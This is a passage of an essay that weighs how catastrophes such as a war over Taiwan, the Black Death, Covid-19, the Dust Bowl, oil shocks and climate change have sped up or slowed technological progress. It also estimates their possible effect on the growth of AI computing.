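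The argument that China would go ahead anyway is strong only for people who think a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and who can't check what China is doing. Rivals sometimes agree on limits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up much to do so, and a limit on training powerful models would require them to give up far more.

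### A war over Taiwan

This rivalry could most easily lead to destruction in Taiwan. China claims the island, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the main AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

Estimates of the world's dependence on Taiwan vary with what counts as an advanced chip. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the capacity for making logic chips smaller than 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. For the best chips, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put Taiwan's share at 97% in January 2026. TSMC started making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but at first had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. It plans to eventually have about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona. The Boston Consulting Group and the association forecast that in 2032 Taiwan will still have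 47% of the world's advanced capacity and the United States will have 28%.

A Chinese blockade could stop production in Taiwan without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' worth of liquefied natural gas, which generates almost half its electricity. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of global output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much.

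The closest precedent may be America's wartime rubber shortage. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the United States' natural rubber, which the country couldn't produce at home. Although many people had foreseen the danger, the shortage lowered productivity and weakened the armed forces, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. But the United States then built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing, and by 1944 it was making more than 700,000 tons a year.

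Chips would be much harder to replace than natural rubber, because German and American chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber before the war. A modern chip factory needs machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, can build, and thousands of experienced engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four years to go from announcement to full production, even in peacetime and with subsidies and help from the head office.

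A rough calculation shows how much such a war could slow the growth of AI computing capacity. Suppose, as in the example of an investment crash, that the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year and that each chip lasts five years. The war stops Taiwanese production for three years. Each year, factories elsewhere deliver a fifth of what the whole world received in the year before the war, which is a generous assumption if Bessent's figure is right. New chips would then do little more than replace old ones. After three years, the world would have about 8% more computing capacity than when the war began, instead of eight times as much.

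Better software could make up some of the difference. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, so researchers got nearly three times as much out of each chip every year. If that figure is rounded up to three, chips and software together would multiply AI's effective computing power by six each year in peacetime. How war would change that rate depends on what happens to software.

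| Yearly gain from software during the war | Position after three years, compared with peace |
|---|---|
| 3 times, as before | 13 months behind |
| 1.7 times, half the usual pace | 2 years behind |
| 5.8 times | Level |

To make up for the chips lost in a war over Taiwan, researchers would have to improve software almost sixfold every year. Software progress seems more likely to slow, since they would have too few computers for experiments. If the number of chips tripled every year after the war instead of doubling, it would take another five years to return to its prewar path. If a singularity is otherwise due within the next few years, the war would therefore probably delay it.

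The delay is still shorter than one might expect, because AI improves so quickly in this example. If rivalry with China makes AI progress 10% faster, which is only a guess, ten years' progress would take about 11 months less. If a war delays progress by two years, rivalry still brings a singularity closer on average, unless it raises the chance of war in that decade by more than 45 percentage points.

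That calculation includes only the loss of chips, but a war between two nuclear powers might go beyond a blockade. If it destroyed enough cities, universities and power stations to set AI back by fifty years, rivalry would only have to raise the chance of such a war by less than two percentage points to cancel its whole advantage.

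## Pandemics: the Black Death and the Covid-19 vaccines

The Black Death, the plague that reached Sicily in October 1347 and crossed Europe within about five years, killed roughly 40% of Europeans but, unlike a war, left their fields, tools, buildings and books intact. It also struck almost at random. Venice and Florence each lost about 60% of their people, while Milan escaped fairly lightly. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, report that a city's size, density and trade connections did not predict how many of its people died. This makes it easier than usual to separate the catastrophe's effects from those of other events at the time.

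### Scarce workers and labour-saving inventions

David Herlihy, a historian of medieval Italy, argued in lectures in 1985 that the plague made labour expensive and so encouraged people to adopt technology that could replace it. Historians have since dropped some of his other conclusions, according to American Scientist's review of *The Black Death and the Transformation of the West* (1998), but economic historians have developed this argument further.

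When a plague kills many workers but leaves the land intact, landowners have to compete for labour, so wages rise and rents fall. If a scribe's wage doubles, a machine that replaces ten scribes may be worth building when it wasn't before. In *The Black Death and the origins of the 'Great Divergence' across Europe*, Pamuk (2007) finds that between the 1340s and the mid-fifteenth century, real wages roughly doubled in most cities with good records. Interest rates fell, which made equipment cheaper to finance. Pamuk sees three technologies as responses to higher wages and lower interest rates: the printing press, larger ships with smaller crews, and firearms, which let rulers get more out of expensive soldiers.

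This would be directed innovation, but some of the examples are doubtful. Florence was ordering cannon in 1326, two decades before the plague. Pamuk traces the demand for books to the growth of universities in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and Gutenberg began printing about a hundred years after the plague arrived. The high cost of scribes may well have helped him find customers, but it is hard to say how much.

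A more ambitious version connects the plague to the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the new machines were profitable in Britain because wages were high and energy was cheap, and that they would have lost money in a low-wage country. The World Economic Forum's *What does the Black Death teach us about development?* (2014) reports that he attributes those high wages partly to the plague. But in most of Europe the wage gains had disappeared by about 1600, so something else must have kept wages high in the northwest.

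Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth suggest that sheep farming kept labour scarce after the Black Death. Farmers turned empty fields into pasture, where women could do more of the work. Women who earned wages married later and had fewer children, so the population recovered slowly. Jedwab and colleagues mention two difficulties with this explanation: people also married late in parts of central Europe that stagnated, and poorer people in England seem to have married late a century before the plague.

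### The same plague with different results

In 1300 about half of the English were serfs, who owed dues to a lord and could not freely leave. By 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. Landowners had tried to keep their workers with laws that capped wages and restricted movement, but these soon failed, as Bailey (2025) notes in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*. Serfs who left could usually find another landowner who had empty farms and asked few questions. But in eastern Europe, lords imposed serfdom or made it harsher, and it lasted until the nineteenth century.

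In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. Scarcity makes each worker more valuable, so a lord gains more by using force. But it also improves workers' options elsewhere, so force is more likely to drive them away. The second effect was stronger in Western Europe, which had more towns for workers to go to.

Egypt did worse than England because its crops depended on canals and dykes rather than rain. These took about the same labour to maintain however many people they fed. After the plague there were too few workers to maintain them, so the system decayed and floods ruined farmland. The historian Stuart Borsch estimates that real wages eventually fell by more than two thirds. Pamuk thinks this is far too pessimistic and that wages rose at first, then fell back to about their old level. On either estimate, Egypt's losses are a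 warning for modern economies, which rely on power grids and chip factories that also need a minimum number of skilled people to run.

Before the plague, Tuscany was one of the most urban and advanced regions of Europe. A century later its economy was stagnating while Holland's was growing quickly. Pamuk argues that this was because Dutch towns and rural workshops could expand without much interference from monopolies, while the authorities in Tuscany strengthened monopolies there. He thinks some of these institutional differences must have existed before 1350. If so, the plague mattered mainly because it helped places whose institutions were already flexible.

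Some old institutions survived the plague, contrary to what the breakdown mechanism would require. Sheilagh Ogilvie's database contains 943 observations of guild activity from the fourteenth century and 1,753 from the fifteenth, although the surviving records aren't a random sample. Jedwab and colleagues also find that the areas with the most deaths later had fewer and larger states, which would have hindered European progress if rivalry among many small states was driving it.

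During the Black Death, towns also lost skills through persecution. Townspeople blamed Jews for the disease and killed or expelled about half of Europe's Jewish communities, which included many merchants, bankers and doctors. Cities that did this had population growth 30% slower per century than cities that protected their Jewish residents.

### Did English technology improve?

High wages don't show that technology advanced, because they can rise merely from having fewer workers on the same land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two effects with a simple equation:

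W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α.

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land and L is the number of workers. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly wages fall as more people work the same land. If α is 0.5, halving the workforce raises wages by 41% without any new invention, and wages return to their old level when the population does.

In 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300. If inventions had raised productivity by a fifth between those dates, wages would have been a fifth higher. The full model, which adds capital and other refinements, gives no productivity growth from 1250 to 1590, then growth of about 2% a decade until 1800.

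*Microbes and Markets* (2016), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Clark finds that the English economy became more efficient while people were scarce, but lost this gain when the population recovered in the sixteenth century. He finds no sign that scarce labour sped up technological progress in the long run.

All this work is weakened by its reliance on wage records from a limited range of jobs. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2026), in *The commercialization of labour markets*, looked at a much wider range and found a large group of English workers whose real wages didn't rise after the plague. That makes the productivity estimates less certain. It also weakens Herlihy's argument, since employers of those workers had no new reason to replace them.

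The plague could still have had a delayed effect. Bouscasse and colleagues list the decline of feudalism and the spread of printing among the possible causes of growth after 1600, and the plague may have contributed to both. In that case the benefit took about 250 years to show up in English productivity.

A smaller outbreak had a clearer lasting effect on the direction of economic development. Marczinek (2026) used Danish toll records to study the plague in parts of northern Europe from 1708 to 1712. Scarce labour changed which goods the affected regions were relatively good at producing, and the change was still visible half a century after their populations had recovered.

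### Covid-19: from a sequence to a vaccine in eleven months

Covid-19 killed a far smaller share of people than the Black Death. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population. Governments, companies and laboratories could therefore respond, and they did so quickly. Vaccines typically take ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Moderna, working with the US National Institutes of Health, developed one in less than a year.

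| Step, for Moderna's vaccine | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 10 January | 0 |
| Moderna ships doses for testing | 24 February | 45 |
| Phase 1 begins, to test safety and doses | 16 March | 66 |
| Phase 2 begins, with 600 volunteers | 29 May | 140 |
| Phase 3 begins, with about 30,000 volunteers | 27 July | 199 |
| Moderna announces first results | 16 November | 311 |
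| US regulators authorise the vaccine | 18 December | 343 |

A similar vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech received American authorisation a week earlier.

A company normally finishes one trial phase, studies the results and raises more money before it starts the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how some phases overlapped in 2020 with one another and with animal studies. The programme of that name, run by the American health and defence departments, paid for much of this work. Like the wartime research office, it backed several approaches at once, supporting six vaccines of three types.

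Companies also began large-scale production during the trials, at the risk of having to throw every dose away. The government took on much of that risk. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer paid for its own research, but the government placed a $1.95 billion order with it, conditional on authorisation. GAO found that development otherwise followed traditional practices, which suggests that the speed came mostly from taking financial risks rather than compromising volunteers' safety.

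The pandemic itself also sped up research in a way that money couldn't, though only research on the pandemic. Moderna recruited its 30,000 volunteers in less than three months, and then had to wait until enough of them fell ill. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had developed symptomatic Covid-19, compared with 11 in a vaccinated group of about the same size. That is an efficacy of 1 − 11/185, or about 94%, which matches the figure in *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect as many cases.

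### What scientists already had

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine instructs cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. *How Did We Get Here* traces the largely public research behind these vaccines from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first experimental versions, made in France in 1993. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked much less inflammation. The University of Pennsylvania had demoted Karikó a decade earlier, after she failed to win grants for this kind of work.

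mRNA is also fragile, so developers wrap it in tiny particles of fat, or lipids, that protect it and help it enter cells. American regulators had approved a drug that used lipid particles to deliver another kind of RNA in 2018. Moderna had already tried the combination of mRNA and lipids against Zika and several other viruses, according to *The 2020 Pandemic*.

The vaccine targeted the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to get into cells. The protein changes shape in the process, and the best antibodies recognise the earlier shape. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* describes the two small substitutions that hold the protein in that shape in Moderna's design. Scientists had worked out the method on the virus that causes MERS, a disease identified in 2012.

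So an earlier, much smaller outbreak had prompted some of the necessary research. But interest in such work tends to fade as the danger passes. By 2016 a team led by Peter Hotez in Texas had a vaccine against SARS, a related disease that had spread in 2003, but could not find the money to test it in people.

*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. All three faced the same emergency, but the two successful companies had already spent years on research and clinical trials. HIV is a harsher example of how need isn't always enough to produce a vaccine. It has killed more than 40 million people since the 1980s, and there is still no vaccine for it.

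### Why so much research followed

Drug companies usually do more research on diseases with bigger markets. Agarwal and Gaule (2021), in *What Drives Innovation?*, measured this effect by counting clinical trials for the deadliest diseases. They found an elasticity of about one half, so a disease with four times the market attracts about twice as many trials. The response to Covid-19 was 4 to 26 times greater than expected from the size of its market, so market size accounts for at most about a quarter of it.

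Agarwal and Gaule give much of the credit to public institutions and government incentives. Economics Observatory, discussing their work, notes that American vaccine candidates reached trials faster than European ones, and that some researchers may have wanted to help or to gain recognition. It also suggests that progress on a new disease may be unusually easy because nobody has used up the obvious ideas. If so, Covid-19 would be a poor guide to how much an emergency could speed up progress in a mature field.

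The total number of clinical trials started worldwide rose by 38% in 2020. This is better evidence than most that a crisis can increase research as well as redirect it, but many of the trials were of little use. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration examined nearly 2,900 groups of patients in trials of Covid-19 treatments, and judged that only about 5% belonged to randomised trials large enough to give a reliable answer. One such trial, Britain's RECOVERY, found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

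### The research that stopped

Agarwal and Gaule report that the number of new trials for other diseases fell by less than 2% between 2019 and 2020, so by this measure Covid-19 displaced very little other research. But the measure counts every trial that started, even if it later struggled to find patients. Medidata, whose software runs many clinical trials, reported that the average site recruited 65% fewer new patients in March 2020 than a year earlier.

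Published work shows a larger loss. Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer analysed 3.6 million papers for *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences* (2022) and estimated that publications on topics unrelated to Covid-19 dropped by 10–12% and published clinical trials by 24%. In July 2020 Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, estimated that the pandemic had cost the agency about $10 billion worth of research, nearly as much as Operation Warp Speed's initial budget.

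Laboratories and schools closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 American and European scientists in April 2020 for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*. Average working time had fallen from 61 to 54 hours a week, and laboratory scientists had lost far more research time than those who worked mainly on computers. Scientists with a child aged five or under had a 17% larger drop in research time, other things being equal.

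By January 2021, scientists had regained most of their lost working hours. But a second survey by several of the same researchers found that scientists who weren't studying Covid-19 had started about a third fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Some of the missing projects were probably only postponed, but others may never be started. Since a project can take years to produce a paper, much of the damage would not show up in publication counts from 2020 and 2021.

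### What lasted

Most of the benefit of the Covid-19 vaccines was protection from Covid-19. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. Those people wouldn't have needed saving without the pandemic, so the vaccines count as a net gain for technology only if they also helped with something else.

There are some signs that the Covid-19 vaccines sped up work on other mRNA medicines. Moderna's vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection, went from its first trial in 2020 to American approval in May 2024, much faster than the usual ten years. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disorder using a gene editor delivered as mRNA in lipid particles, which they had designed for him in six months. Moderna and Merck reported in January 2026 that a personalised mRNA treatment had roughly halved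 the risk of melanoma returning or killing the patient over five years, although that trial began in 2019, before the pandemic.

Vaccine development hasn't generally kept the pace it reached during the Covid-19 emergency. A tuberculosis vaccine called M72 gave good results in a mid-sized trial in 2018, but the final trial didn't begin until 2024. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries, and no government treated the trial as an emergency.

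The pandemic also led many Americans to distrust mRNA vaccines, the technology it had promoted, and some of the leading sceptics took office in 2025. That May, the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled a $590 million award to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic flu. In August it began closing 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that such vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections like Covid-19 and flu. Their protection against infection does fade quickly, but they have protected people much better against severe illness and death. The cuts did not extend to other uses of mRNA, such as cancer treatment.

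In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation, offered Moderna up to $54 million, less than a tenth of the cancelled award, for a final trial of its bird flu vaccine. The following month Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company had no plans to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because opposition from American officials made it too hard to earn the money back.

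## Climate and energy shocks

Climate change does its damage over decades, so people have far longer than they had with Covid-19 to invent a response or put it off. One argument holds that the damage will force a technological leap. Failing crops and flooded cities would make hardier crops, clean power and ways of cooling the planet so valuable that companies would rush to develop them, and frightened governments would eventually fund research on a wartime scale.

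The opposite argument is that environmental damage will consume the surplus on which research depends. Scientists can work only if other people produce more food, power and equipment than they use. Rich countries on average spend under 3% of GDP on research and development, so a loss of a few per cent of GDP would be as large as the whole research budget, although the cuts wouldn't all fall on research. In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon combined the two arguments, holding that scarcity increases a society's need for ingenuity but can also reduce its supply of ingenuity, because people fight over what is left.

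### Inventing for ruined land

During the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, drought and dust storms damaged more than 400,000 square kilometres of the American Plains. In *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, Hornbeck finds that land in badly eroded counties lost much of its value and did not regain it for decades. Farmers recovered less than a quarter of the initial loss by changing how they used the land.

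Seed companies make the most money in large, productive markets, so they might have given up on these farmers' ruined land and bred crops for healthier places. In *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, Moscona (2025) examined plant breeding for 43 crops between 1920 and 1960. For each crop, he calculated how much of its land lay in parts of the Plains that had lost over three quarters of their topsoil. He counted the new varieties released each year using a government list, because breeders couldn't patent most seeds at the time.

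Before 1930, the number of new varieties followed a similar trend for the crops that erosion would later damage most and for other crops. Breeders favoured the damaged crops from the mid-1930s and still did in the 1950s. Moscona estimates that the Dust Bowl increased the number of new varieties by 18% for a crop with typical damage. When he shuffled the damage figures among the crops 1,000 times, he almost never got a result as strong as the real one.

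Inventors also filed more patents on chemicals and soil treatment for the damaged crops, but not on harvesters and other machines. The response was strongest for crops such as corn that breeders could easily hybridise, since hybrids withstood drought better. Federal research stations did not shift their experiments toward the damaged crops, so need seems to have driven the response without emergency spending.

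The new varieties seem to have protected farmers who could use them. Two equally eroded counties could fare differently if one grew sorghum, which had suffered widely and so attracted breeders, while the other grew soybeans, which had suffered less. By Moscona's estimate, erosion changed the logarithm of a county's land value by

E × (−1.42 + 12.0 × I),

where E is the share of the county's land that eroded badly and I is the average share of badly eroded land under the same crops in other Plains counties. If a fifth of a county's land eroded badly and its crops had suffered nowhere else, its land lost about 25% of its value. If I was 6%, the loss was about 13%, and at 12% it disappeared.

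But Moscona found no sign that the new varieties raised land values outside the Plains, or in parts of the Plains that had escaped heavy erosion. The varieties repaired damage without making farming elsewhere more productive. The study also can't show that total invention rose, because it compares damaged crops with less damaged ones, and breeders may have neglected the less damaged crops to work on the others.

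The economic historian Richard Sutch is more optimistic. He thinks seed companies used their profits from the drought years to fund research that later raised yields in normal years too. The long-lasting shift that Moscona found is consistent with this view, but it could also have lasted because the topsoil hadn't come back and farmers on the Plains still needed hardy crops.

### Crops for a hotter climate

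Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, applied similar methods to rising temperatures in the United States. They measured how much each crop's exposure to extreme heat had increased since the mid-twentieth century, counting only temperatures too hot for that crop to grow well. They found that this increase had led breeders to release about 20% more varieties of the average crop. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased, while other farming patents did not.

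They then estimated how much less damage heat did to land values where farmers had more of this technology, and compared the result with a scenario in which the technology had not responded to heat.

| Period | Damage offset by new technology | 95% confidence interval | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1960 | 19.9% | 15.3–24.5% | 80.1% |
| Projected to 2050 | 15.1% | 9.8–20.5% | 84.9% |
| Projected to 2100 | 13.0% | 7.6–18.5% | 87.0% |

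By these estimates, four fifths of the damage remained, even though the United States is rich and has an excellent seed industry. American breeders also responded very little to rising heat in other countries, so farmers elsewhere may have gained less.

The true share could be smaller still. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, objects that Moscona and Sastry didn't measure each county's access to new technology directly. They inferred it from the heat that the same crops had suffered in other counties, assuming that breeders had responded to that heat. But hot decades tend to be hot everywhere, so this figure is almost the same as the county's own heat. Fitzgerald thinks technology appears to help only because extra heat does less harm where heat has already ruined most of the crop. When he used counts of new varieties and patents instead, the protective effect shrank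 by at least 99.8%, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero.

That objection is serious, but Fitzgerald's counts also have a weakness. Many new varieties have nothing to do with heat, so a simple count could miss the benefit of the few that do. Moscona's Dust Bowl study measures access to technology in a similar way, but he reports that the results hold when he includes actual variety releases. Both studies have stronger evidence that breeders changed direction than that this change protected farmers.

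### When oil became expensive

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, after Arab producers cut supplies, and more than doubled after the 1979 Iranian revolution. Popp (1999), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, sorted American patents into 22 kinds of energy technology, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat, and compared their share of all patents with energy prices. He found that a 10% rise in price increased energy's share of patents by about 6%, mostly within a year. Some of the first inventions were probably ideas that companies already had and could now sell.

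Energy prices peaked in 1981, but patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, while prices were still rising. Popp thinks inventors had used up the best opportunities. As evidence, he shows that later inventors cited newer energy patents less often than older ones, even after he adjusted for changes in citation habits. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge affected patenting about twice as much as changes in price did. Popp (2002), the published version of the study, also reports that both had strong effects. Popp expects a burst of invention after a price rise to be short.

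Popp measured energy's share of patents, so his results show that invention shifted toward energy but not whether it rose overall. Growth in American output per hour slowed from nearly 3% a year between the late 1940s and 1973 to about half that rate over the next two decades. Economists disagree about how much of the slowdown oil prices caused, but the shocks didn't bring a general acceleration.

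Falling oil prices ended some promising energy research. The chemist Stanley Whittingham joined Exxon in 1972 and developed a rechargeable lithium battery there. Exxon dropped the project in the early 1980s as oil became cheaper, and the Reagan administration cut federal energy research. John Goodenough in Oxford and Akira Yoshino in Japan improved the battery, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for video cameras.

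### How solar power and batteries became cheap

Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s, in today's money. By 2025 Chinese factories were selling them for around ten cents a watt. The oil crisis helped start this fall in price, since Japan launched a large solar research programme in 1974 and the American government began buying panels to encourage manufacturers. But most of the fall came after the crisis had ended, and in the 2000s the main push came from subsidies. Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and Chinese companies built enormous factories to supply the market.

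Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market, and the company research and larger factories they encouraged, accounted for about 60% of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. Lithium-ion batteries, by contrast, had their first large market in consumer electronics, and subsidies for electric cars came later. The average price of a battery pack fell from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Trancik attribute more than half of an earlier fall in the cost of lithium-ion cells to research, mainly in chemistry and materials, and roughly 30% to larger-scale production.

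Concern about climate change was one reason for the German subsidies, so the prospect of catastrophe did help. But the programmes worked because they lasted for many years in stable countries. Solar panels become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number ever made doubles, so a tenfold fall in price takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in that total.

A brief crisis can't do much to make solar panels cheaper. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years, and an energy shock doubles sales for one year. By the end of that year, panels would be about 6% cheaper than without the shock, a price they would otherwise have reached about ten months later. If sales then returned to their old path, the lead would shrink to about five months after another three years.

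The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, caused a shock of this kind by closing the Strait of Hormuz to normal tanker traffic. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* says that the closure disrupted about a fifth of the world's oil supply, or 18.4 million barrels a day, and that other sources could quickly replace only about 7 million. Chinese exports of solar panels in March were over 80% higher than a year earlier, according to NPR's *The Iran war has pushed some countries away from oil* (2026). The Philippines, which declared an energy emergency, tripled its purchases in the first quarter, Gas Outlook (2026) reports.

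Countries could switch quickly because the panels were already cheap. Renewables made up 49.4% of the world's power capacity in 2025, before the war (Fortune, 2026). This is evidence that a shock can speed up the spread of a technology, which is easier than inventing one. But the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that several Asian and European countries burned more coal in place of gas, while high prices held back electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh.

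### How much damage warming does

Estimates of the economic damage from climate change vary enormously, and one of the most influential has been retracted because of errors. In April 2024, three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research calculated in *Nature* that climate change would make the world 19% poorer within 26 years and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Central banks used the study widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025).

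The study compared weather with economic growth in about 1,600 regions over four decades. Critics found that faulty data from Uzbekistan for 1995 to 1999 had distorted the results. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%. The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that their revised estimate of the loss for the first 26 years is 17%, with a wider margin of error. It also reports that one critic, Christof Schötz, still thinks the researchers understate the uncertainty.

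A loss of 23% by 2100 is close to what Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated in 2015. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus estimated that 3°C of warming would lower output by only about 3%, but Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that each degree lowers world output by 12%.

For a forced leap to break even, warming would have to raise annual growth by 0.04 percentage points for 75 years to offset a 3% loss by 2100. Offsetting a 23% loss would take 0.35 points, and the retracted 62% estimate would take 1.3. The smallest increase doesn't seem impossible. The middle one would require a lasting productivity gain across the whole economy, and the farming studies found nothing like that even in their own sector.

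Much of the disagreement is about whether a hot year lowers output once or slows growth permanently. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 versions of the calculation in 2021. Versions in which temperature affects only the level of output mostly gave losses of 1–3% by 2100, while versions in which it affects the growth rate gave anything from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Past data couldn't show which versions were better. The answer largely determines whether climate damage could stall the feedback loop that Land describes.

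The harm to health is easier to see. The Lancet Countdown, an international research group, estimated in 2025 that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, and that the death rate from heat had risen 23% since the 1990s. Cold still kills many more people than heat, so milder winters offset some of these deaths. Heat also reduces the supply of skills. Joshua Goodman and colleagues found that in American schools without air conditioning, students learned about 1% less in a school year that was 1°F hotter. Air conditioning removed most of the effect, which again suggests that rich countries can protect themselves with existing technology.

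Evidence on political stability is weaker. Katharine Mach and colleagues asked eleven experts in 2019 how much climate had influenced armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' best estimates ranged from 3% to 20% of the risk, and they considered poverty and weak government more important. They expected climate's influence to grow with further warming.

Most estimates find that climate change harms hot, poor countries most, while the United States, China, Europe, Japan and South Korea do most of the world's research. Climate change could therefore cause terrible suffering without much slowing advanced technology. But the people it hurts most are the least able to pay for inventions, so their need may not attract much research, as happened with tuberculosis vaccines.

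### Cooling the planet in an emergency

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The best-studied method is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, as volcanoes do. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or two.

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most obvious technology that climate disaster might force on the world, because it is cheap and could work within months. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years, less than Amazon expected to invest each week in 2026. Most of the money would go on a new kind of high-flying tanker aircraft. Developing the aircraft would be ordinary engineering and would do little to bring superhuman AI closer.

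So far, warming hasn't produced anything like a wartime research programme. Harvard abandoned a small outdoor geoengineering experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025, a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on ways to cool the planet, and a start-up called Stardust raised $60 million, but Florida banned geoengineering. If a severe heatwave or famine persuaded a government to try it, success would reduce the pressure to invent anything better.

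Geoengineering with stratospheric particles could make later catastrophes worse. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, most of the warming they had been offsetting would return within about a decade, while people were still struggling with the first disaster. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine think countries could largely prevent it by keeping spare equipment in several places. Their plan would probably work in a regional war, but not in a collapse that reached every country able to fly the planes.

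### Electricity for AI

An energy shock could also slow AI directly, by making data centres more expensive to run or leaving them without power. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.7% of the world's total. Their use grew by 17% that year, and by 50% at centres built mainly for AI. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the total. Growth would be much faster if the energy needed for a given AI task hadn't fallen at least tenfold each year. But people now use AI for video, long reasoning and autonomous agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

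Higher electricity prices alone would probably not slow AI much. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion, written off over five years, and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour. Running at full power all year, the centre would spend about $0.7 billion on electricity, compared with $8 billion a year for the building and equipment. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only 8%. The Hormuz crisis didn't raise costs even that much for data centres in the United States, where wholesale electricity prices barely changed between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Prices in the European Union and Japan rose by more than 30% over the same period.

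A physical shortage is more dangerous, because chips can't run without power. Developers already wait for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines, and the IEA thinks these bottlenecks make the fastest forecasts for AI's growth less likely. A disaster that damaged power stations or the factories that make electrical equipment would lengthen these waits. Some American companies are building their own gas plants, but to supply a data centre reliably, a plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the centre uses. Attackers have also targeted data centres in conflict zones.

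AI companies are paying for new energy technology themselves. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth sudden swings in the power that AI chips draw. One operator has signed a contract for the largest battery project ever, with four times the energy capacity of the previous record. Much of this spending would stop if investment in AI collapsed.

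## Cyber crises and AI incidents

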